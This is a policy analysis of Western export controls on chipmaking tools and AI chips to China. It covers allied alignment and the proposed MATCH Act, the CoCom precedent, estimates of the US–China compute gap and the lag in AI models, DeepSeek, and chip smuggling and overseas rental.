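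EU members have no entity list, so they must use sanctions law to single out a company. Japan's list covers firms tied to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. When CSIS surveyed them, no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies, though Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025. Unlike Washington, allies do not forbid their citizens to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, because they do not accept the American view that such work could support weapons of mass destruction, though Taiwan and South Korea restrict some of it under other laws. Allied licence requirements may also be less strict than American ones, since Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial.

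The law was not the only cause of this. The Dutch and the Japanese acted under powers they already had, and CSIS concludes that their earlier reluctance must have come at least partly from weak diplomacy or a lack of political will. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan did not start enforcement until July and the Netherlands until September, which gave China time to buy more equipment. A *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites found that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

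The United States did not wait for South Korea to act. Its December 2024 rule required American licenses for equipment and HBM shipped from South Korea, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. The legal basis was that a foreign machine containing any American-origin chip falls under US law. The rule counts chips made with American machines as American, which CSIS thinks covers practically every chip in the world.

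### Who gains by selling

When two countries make interchangeable machines, each has a reason to sell while the other abstains. In a simple example, each values a complete denial at 8 and its own sales to China at 5. If both withhold, each gets 8. If only one sells, it also takes the other's customers and gets 10, while the other gets nothing. If both sell, each gets 5. Each does better by selling whatever the other does, so both sell and end up worse off than if both had withheld. American and Japanese toolmakers are in roughly this position, which explains why American firms barred from servicing Chinese factories resent a Japanese rival that is allowed to.

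EUV machines present a different problem. No competitor can undercut ASML, so the Netherlands can cut off non-members' supply on its own. But it bears the commercial cost, while every member of the coalition benefits. The obvious remedy is to compensate the Netherlands.

Chipmaking equipment companies earn a large share of their revenue in China. China provided about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does. The controls raised some of these figures because customers who feared a ban bought early, so part of the later decline would have happened anyway.

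Members still have several reasons to comply. The Dutch appear to have accepted the American assessment of the danger in the EUV case. Foreign machines also contain American parts, including the light sources ASML gets from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could withhold these from its allies. Samsung and SK Hynix own memory plants in China and need American permission to bring American tools into them, which Washington now grants a year at a time. China presses members not to comply, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch alignment with the United States.

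### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to adopt export controls as strict as the American ones. If they missed it, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, gives the sponsors' reasoning that China cannot make its own advanced chips without the chipmaking tools these controls cover, and probably will not be able to for years.

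The House version is the text the committee took up that month, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate version is the one its sponsors want to add to the annual defence bill, as Zhang and amuse on X describe it.

| | House committee text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 240 days | 150 days |
| Extension | One, of up to 60 days | One, of up to 90 days |
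| What triggers US controls on allied firms | Officials cannot certify that every allied supplier has matched | Officials find that an ally has not matched, that diplomacy has run out and that delay would do material harm |

Both would cover immersion DUV machines and servicing. The House text counts remote diagnosis, software updates and training as servicing. It would bar shipments of tools and parts to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and to any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. A foreign machine would fall under American law if it contained any controlled American content. Foreign-owned plants already running in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt. An amendment removed a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures.

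If an ally matched the American controls, the United States could lift them for that ally's exporters, but they would return within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own. Officials would also report on what incentives allies might need, but the bill provides none. The House text would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as carving the controls into stone.

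Buyers who know that a ban is coming will stock up before the deadline, as they did in 2023. The House text requires officials who want an extension to certify that it is in the national interest despite this risk. Allies could have up to 300 days under the House version and up to 240 under the Senate's.

In early December 2026 the bill was still before Congress, though the House committee had approved it by 36 votes to 8. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called for it to be passed as part of the defence bill, and the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told *The Epoch Times* that it expected the measure to be included. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, thought that scrutiny of Nvidia over possible security breaches involving China had shifted opinion in Congress towards stricter controls, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export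 controls with Trump*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. A lapse might only delay the bill, because the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, is one of its sponsors.

The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the bill. Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and his trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do". Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to set controls by agreement and denies that European controls have gaps. A French minister promised a European response if firms such as ASML suffered, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV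 neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", and the state-run Global Times' *US’ policy recklessness to stifle Europe’s interests* urged Europe not to bear the burden of an American campaign.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's finance chief, who has an obvious interest in saying so, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. Losing the sales would also matter to the coalition, because Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML and the others ahead.

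Some American opponents want to keep the threat and drop the deadline. amuse on X argues that Trump can already press allies and offer them concessions, and that Congress would weaken him by fixing in advance what he may accept. This is a fair point about bargaining, but allies have had since 2023 to close the servicing gap and have not. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, describes a 1998 vote in which he took part. Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. A zero-per-cent threshold would give toolmakers the same motive. Acting on it would be harder for them, because ASML cannot quickly replace its light sources, but the motive would grow with every new American demand.

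### CoCom

The West has run an embargo of this kind before. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and they soon extended it to China. Japan joined in 1952, and membership eventually reached 17 countries. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

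Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard account, separates a strategic embargo, which denies goods that directly help an opponent's forces, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the whole economy. West European governments broadly accepted a strategic embargo. They went along with economic warfare for a few years after the Korean War broke out, then turned against it. In 1954 Britain led a successful push to shorten the embargo lists by almost half. In 1957 it dropped the stricter rules that applied to China, and most other members followed, while the United States kept its own nearly total embargo on China until 1971. Congress had threatened in 1951 to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods eastward, but presidents waived the penalty every time. The MATCH Act would leave much less room for such leniency, because it would allow one short extension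 and no general waiver.

Exceptions weakened the CoCom embargo. They multiplied during the détente of the 1970s, and the United States used them most. Mastanduno thinks CoCom worked best when Washington held its own exporters to the rules it wanted others to follow, and that American laxity gave allies both an excuse and a grievance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, and CoCom regained some of its strictness. By this reasoning, the sale of H200s to China for a fee should make it harder for Washington to ask the Dutch to give up DUV sales.

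In 1982 President Reagan tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by extending American sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms, without allied governments' consent. Britain and France told companies on their soil to honour their contracts, Reagan withdrew the measure within five months, and the pipeline went ahead. Washington's position is stronger now, because chipmaking machines depend on American parts more than pipeline equipment did. But European governments had a large commercial stake then, as they do now, and they defied Reagan even during the Cold War.

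The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. Export papers described them as simpler models that needed no exception. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to cut submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from a disgruntled employee of a trading company involved in it, and a first Japanese inquiry accepted the firm's denials. A Japanese court later imposed a small fine, while the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but critics pointed out that the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale may have sped up a change already under way.

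CoCom probably had its greatest effect on Soviet computing. Soviet planners copied IBM's computers and American chips, and the KGB stole designs and bought machines through front companies. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet industry permanently behind, since each copy reproduced something American firms were already replacing. It is hard to say how much of the lag the embargo caused, because central planning would have produced some of it anyway. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, which it built largely with its own resources. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that the lists of controlled goods had grown too long to enforce well, and that controls the United States imposed alone cost its firms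 sales without denying the goods to the Soviet bloc.

The Soviet bloc was also a small customer for most Western industries, so they lost little revenue by not selling to it. China, by contrast, buys about a fifth of what ASML sells. Members closed CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, kept common control lists but dropped members' veto over each other's exports, so each government now decides for itself whether to license a sale.

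## How far fewer chips become a lag in AI capability

Even an embargo that every ally enforced would limit only the number and quality of China's chips. To give the coalition a lead, the shortage must also make Chinese AI models weaker than American ones or delay their release. The shortage probably has this effect, but recent comparisons put Chinese models only months behind, a much smaller lag than the difference in compute would suggest.

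### What developers do with compute

Training a model takes compute because chips must adjust the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and the trend has been regular enough for developers to plan around it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the biggest models now need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. Before training a model that large, researchers test new designs and training methods on a smaller scale. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research of this kind.

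A trained model still needs compute each time it answers a user. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could put about ten times as many of them to work, even if the two countries' best models were equally good. A country short of chips might therefore match its rival's best model but run far fewer copies to write software, analyse intelligence or do research.

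### A formula for the lag

Suppose that the compute in the largest American training run grows by a factor of g each year, and that the largest Chinese run always has 1/R as much. To match today's American run, China's runs must grow R-fold. That takes t years, where gᵗ = R, so

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 11 and g = 5, the lag is 2.40 / 1.61 = 1.49 years, or about 18 months. With R = 4 it is about 10 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even a large change in R has only a modest effect. At g = 5, halving R shortens the lag by about five months, whether R falls from 20 to 10 or from 4 to 2. The number of virtual employees rises in direct proportion to compute, so if China doubled its stock of chips, it would shorten its lag by only about five months but could run twice as many AI systems.

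The lag also depends on g, because a follower takes longer to grow 11-fold when growth is slower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts annual growth in frontier training compute at 4.2-fold since 2018, which would lengthen the lag from 18 months to 20. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. If it doubles every 10 months, an 11-fold gap means a lag of nearly three years.

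These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The formula assumes that training compute alone determines capability, both sides' compute grows equally fast, and neither side learns from the other. If China's training compute grew only threefold a year, for example, it would take about 26 months to grow 11-fold.

Several recent comparisons suggest a lag of roughly 4 to 7 months. Under the formula, that lag implies an R of only about 1.7 to 2.6, which is lower than all estimates of the actual ratio.

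### How much less compute China has

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI hardware differ mainly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one. This count treats weak and strong chips as equal, so it probably makes China look better supplied than it is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead uses customs and production records to estimate computing power. Since 2022, 72% of that computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, though counting by location leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. RAND's estimate is higher, at ten to one, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 and 12 to one.

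Anthropic cites the 11-fold figure from a study that it does not name in its text. The figure is an estimate of the American advantage if Washington tightens China's access to American compute. RAND and AI Frontiers estimate a similar ratio without any tightening, so either the study measures something slightly different or, by its estimate, tightening would add little.

Anthropic also reports McGuire's estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by assumed production. The estimate comes from his high case, though Anthropic doesn't say so. It assumes Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double what he thinks likely. In his median case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027, so Anthropic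 quoted the figures less favourable to its own argument.

Epoch AI reached a similar result in September 2026 by a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could get enough memory for. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% under Epoch AI's most generous assumptions. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies compare only Huawei with Nvidia. They leave out other Chinese designers, the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, and the foreign chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented.

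*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports or smuggling to China, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips do three times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and developers do not yet know how much of their work they can do in 4 bits. An IFP study of a different Nvidia chip gave a single figure of 31 times.

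| Source | What it compares | Ratio | Lag at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips | 3 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Computing power acquired since 2022 | 7 | 15 months |
| AI Frontiers | Current computing power | 9 to 12 | 16 to 19 months |
| RAND | Computing power, 2025 | 10 | 17 months |
| Anthropic | Computing power if controls tighten | 11 | 18 months |
| IFP | 2026 production, no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 | 23 to 29 months |
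| Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 26 | 24 months |

Anthropic predicts that with better enforcement, democracies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it does not show how it reached that range. At g = 5, the range corresponds to a ratio between 5 and 25, and the 11-fold estimate falls in the middle. For now, Anthropic says only that American models are at least several months ahead.

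It is also uncertain how much of the compute gap comes from the controls. IFP estimates that if Washington allowed unlimited H200 sales, the American advantage in 2026 production would shrink to somewhere between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. By the formula, that would cut the lag from about two years to between 1 and 14 months. The estimate depends on how many chips Chinese companies would buy, and they have less to spend than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the gap to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire attributes the low spending to the controls, since they keep Chinese companies from buying the chips they would spend the money on. Both explanations are plausible, but if Brookings is even partly right, some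 of the American advantage would remain without the controls.

### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI has measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In January 2026 it reported that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the scores of American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI had earlier found a shorter lag, about three months, for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That comparison is not between countries, since some open models are American. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so the two gaps overlap, but they can diverge if American companies release strong open models or Chinese companies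 stop releasing them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's paper had estimated three to six months. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference, because CAISI included some with unpublished questions, which a developer cannot train for. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, so both estimates come from organizations with a stake in the result.

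Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* uses DeepSeek's V4 to argue that the controls have not produced a significant gap. V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in competitive coding and came close to the leading models in software engineering, though DeepSeek admitted that the model trailed in general knowledge. Eye on China also cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one by March 2026, down from more than 30 percentage points earlier. A difference in scores is hard to translate into months of lag, because models near the top of a test get similar scores even if one would be much more useful on harder work.

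These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead American companies have in models they haven't released publicly. For example, Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, only to selected partners. The comparisons also don't measure how many users each country can serve.

### Why the lag is shorter than the ratio implies

The ratio needs correcting first, because the formula uses the compute in each side's largest training run, while most published estimates give national totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and assumes that a dedicated training cluster accounts for about 128,000 of them. That is 23% of the lowest estimate and less than 5% of the highest.

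A country with fewer chips can partly make up for the shortfall by concentrating them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has ten units of compute split evenly among five laboratories, and each puts a tenth of its share into its largest run. Each of those runs gets 0.2 units. Suppose also that China has one unit, and its leading laboratory holds 40 percent of it and puts a quarter of that into one run. That run gets 0.1 units. The United States has ten times as much compute as China, but its largest runs are only twice the size of China's, so the formula gives a lag of about five months.

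ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks China already has enough compute to build frontier AI and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He may be right about a single training run, but chips being used for that run cannot serve customers or test new ideas. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to the next generation of research, while his own team used most of its resources just to meet customers' orders.

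**Better algorithms** also shorten the lag. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. A follower that can use the newer methods therefore needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same result. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows 15-fold. The lag becomes ln(R) / ln(15) years, which is about 11 months at R = 11 and 6 months at R = 4. These figures assume that Chinese laboratories learn of every improvement at once. Since American companies no longer publish many of their methods, the real lag should be somewhat longer.

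Amodei describes such improvements as "shifting the curve", so that the same money buys a better model. He argues that companies respond by spending more, because a smarter model is worth more, and that the side with more chips still ends up ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown similarly argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gives more actors access to a given capability but also lets the best-equipped ones reach new capabilities first. Better algorithms therefore help China match last year's American models sooner, but don't help it take the lead.

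The controls may have encouraged this kind of research in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to American ones, towards compressing models and running them more cheaply. It also found that around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of language-model projects to modify on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. This is evidence of a response, but Chinese companies had other reasons to want cheap models, and copying a project is much easier than improving a frontier model. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, as Anthropic has pointed out.

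In **distillation**, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of finding or writing good training examples. A former ByteDance researcher, cited by Anthropic, said that Chinese laboratories used it to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

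The evidence for the scale of distillation comes mostly from the American companies that say they are its victims. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which would be a tiny share of the trillions of words on which a large model trains. A small amount of data can still matter in the last stages of training, when a developer teaches the model to reason or use tools. But distillation cannot put the imitator ahead in general, because it can start only after the stronger model is available. It also does not work on a model that its owner does not release. And as Anthropic notes, a laboratory still needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

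Access to foreign chips lowers R directly. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step, the following month. Both came close to leading American models. The company reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or less than two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that frontier AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

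Critics of the controls took this as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek did save a great deal of compute by building V3 so that only a small part of the model worked on each word, training it mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, and rewriting low-level code to get around the H800's slow links. Other laboratories could copy much of this because DeepSeek published its methods and the model.

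Amodei answered that DeepSeek had matched American models that were 7 to 10 months old, at roughly the cost expected if costs kept falling at their usual rate. The $5.6 million also covered only the final run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. He cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and guessed that the major American laboratories had two or three times as many. At R = 2 or 3 the formula gives a lag of 5 to 8 months, close to Amodei's figure, though his guess is rough and the match may be a coincidence.

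The H800s weaken the critics' case further. They existed because of a loophole in the first rule and calculated as fast as the H100, so V3 mainly shows what a good laboratory could do with chips that fast. It is poor evidence about a laboratory with no Nvidia chips. DeepSeek came closer to that situation later, when it tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

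DeepSeek's leaders have consistently said they are short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. McGuire notes that DeepSeek repeated the complaint in December 2025, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. Executives have reasons to stress the shortage, since some want permission to import chips and others want government money for Chinese ones, but their accounts agree with the production estimates.

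Chinese state media do not uniformly call the controls futile, though Anthropic claims that they and Chinese officials are the main Chinese voices doing so. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology, cites a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chip China could then buy was not good enough to train the largest models. *Securities Times*, another state paper, reported that H100s and H200s were still better for heavy training.

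Both sides of the DeepSeek dispute are partly right. The controls did not stop DeepSeek from coming within a year of the frontier with permitted chips and clever engineering. But they do seem to have limited what it could do next, as DeepSeek itself says.

### Whether the lead compounds

Supporters of the controls expect a compute advantage to grow by itself. The Carnegie Endowment describes a commercial route, in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research. Revenue fits that pattern so far. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Anthropic describes a more ambitious technical route, in which AI models take over AI research. The side with more compute can then run more of these artificial researchers and more of their experiments, and so develop better models sooner.

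Measured lags since 2023 show little sign of this. Epoch AI found that the gap varied between 4 and 14 months, and by Stanford's measure it narrowed. But AI did little AI research for most of that period, so past lags are weak evidence about Anthropic's claim.

Faster research could shorten the lag. If AI systems doing research raised the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to 100-fold a year in both countries at the same moment, with R still at 11, the lag would fall from about 11 months to about 6, because the follower would be growing faster too. But each country might speed up only when its own models become good enough to do the research. If China reached that point 11 months after the United States, American effective compute would by then have grown about 60-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old rate. The lag would still be 11 months, but the difference in ability would be far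 larger. If AI does speed up research, a lag in months could badly understate the leader's advantage.

For the lag to grow, China's research would also have to speed up less than America's, which depends on how much research relies on compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and compute at four leading AI developers. In one version of their model, researchers could readily substitute for compute. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they hardly could. If the second version is right, China's many talented engineers cannot make up for missing chips, though a shortage of compute for experiments would also slow the American acceleration. The first version looks better for China, but only while the researchers are human. Automated researchers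 run on chips, and with an eleventh of the compute China could run about an eleventh as many.

*Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts that better algorithms can offset a shortage of chips but still predicts that compute will decide the contest. It also argues that China's chances would improve if AI began to accelerate its own development later, a view that depends on how quickly China can build its own chip industry.

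## Smuggling, rented computing and the effort to stop them

Chinese laboratories will depend on foreign AI chips until China can make enough good ones of its own, and the controls have only partly kept foreign chips out of reach. Smugglers bring some into China, usually through a third country. Chinese companies rent others from data centres abroad. A company sends its data and programs over the internet to chips in Malaysia, for example, and gets back only the results. According to an October 2026 estimate, smuggling and renting together supply almost half of China's AI compute.

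### Diversion and rental

Reselling a smuggled chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, so a fairly open market has grown up there. Most of the chips are diverted in a third country, where a company orders servers as if for its own use and they end up with someone else. Until November 2026 most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence, so shipping the servers there was usually legal. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and found that restricted Nvidia chips probably also reach China through university purchases.

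Rental grew out of an ambiguity in the October 2023 rule, which barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether this covered a chip that stays in Malaysia but is used by a Chinese customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. In August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a strong model called Kimi K3, a US agency was mapping the rentals, which were then legal (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

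Rented chips are more useful to a laboratory than their number suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks six leading Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Chinese laboratories can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. This is one researcher's inference, though it is consistent with the production figures.

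### How much gets through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the number from indirect evidence. The first serious estimate for 2024 came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. They multiplied the number of vendors that journalists had found in China by a guess at how many chips each sold in a year, and got 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

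Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling through the end of 2025 from both the supply side and the demand side. For the supply-side estimate, Epoch AI added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

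The last guess, the share of smuggling that investigators detect, matters most. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total would be 520,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they detect a tenth, and about 160,000 if they detect four-fifths. Epoch AI's own estimate by this method was 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

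On the demand side, it repeated the CNAS method with newer reports and estimated 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same chips are probably counted in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is not independent either, because its analyst started from the CNAS number.

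Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that pass through a port on their way elsewhere, but a gap of $3.2 billion in one product is hard to explain that way.

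In an October 2026 estimate covering all the channels, IFP attributed about 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and about 22% to smuggling, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives IFP's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, well below Epoch AI's figure.

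| Channel | Share of China's compute, 2026 (IFP) | H100-equivalents | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 24% | about 1 million | ChinaTalk puts the share at a fifth; landlords seldom name their tenants |
| Smuggled chips | 22% | about 1 million* | Epoch AI's range to the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 54%* | about 2.5 million* | Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output run from 220,000* to 880,000; licences for nearly 900,000 American chips do not show how many arrived |
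| Total | 100% | 4.6 million | ChinaTalk's count in April was 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Starred figures are calculations from the others, with one B300 counted as 3.54 H100s.

Before Washington restricted rentals, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with rented compute growing from 1 million to 2.8 million and supplying more than 40% of the increase. The true figure for rentals could be higher, because Chinese companies can also rent from ordinary American cloud providers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's compute.

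### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, that figure is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary, which prosecutors call Company-1. Prosecutors specify that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there, because it had no capacity to store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore estimates that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

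Mint describes what is presumably the same indictment, since it gives the same $510 million figure. In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to confirm that a company still had its Nvidia servers. According to prosecutors, the servers the officer saw were dummies. BIS had held Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so other investigations may be under way that no estimate yet includes.

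Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026, has chips in Malaysian data centres. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, but they may also have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

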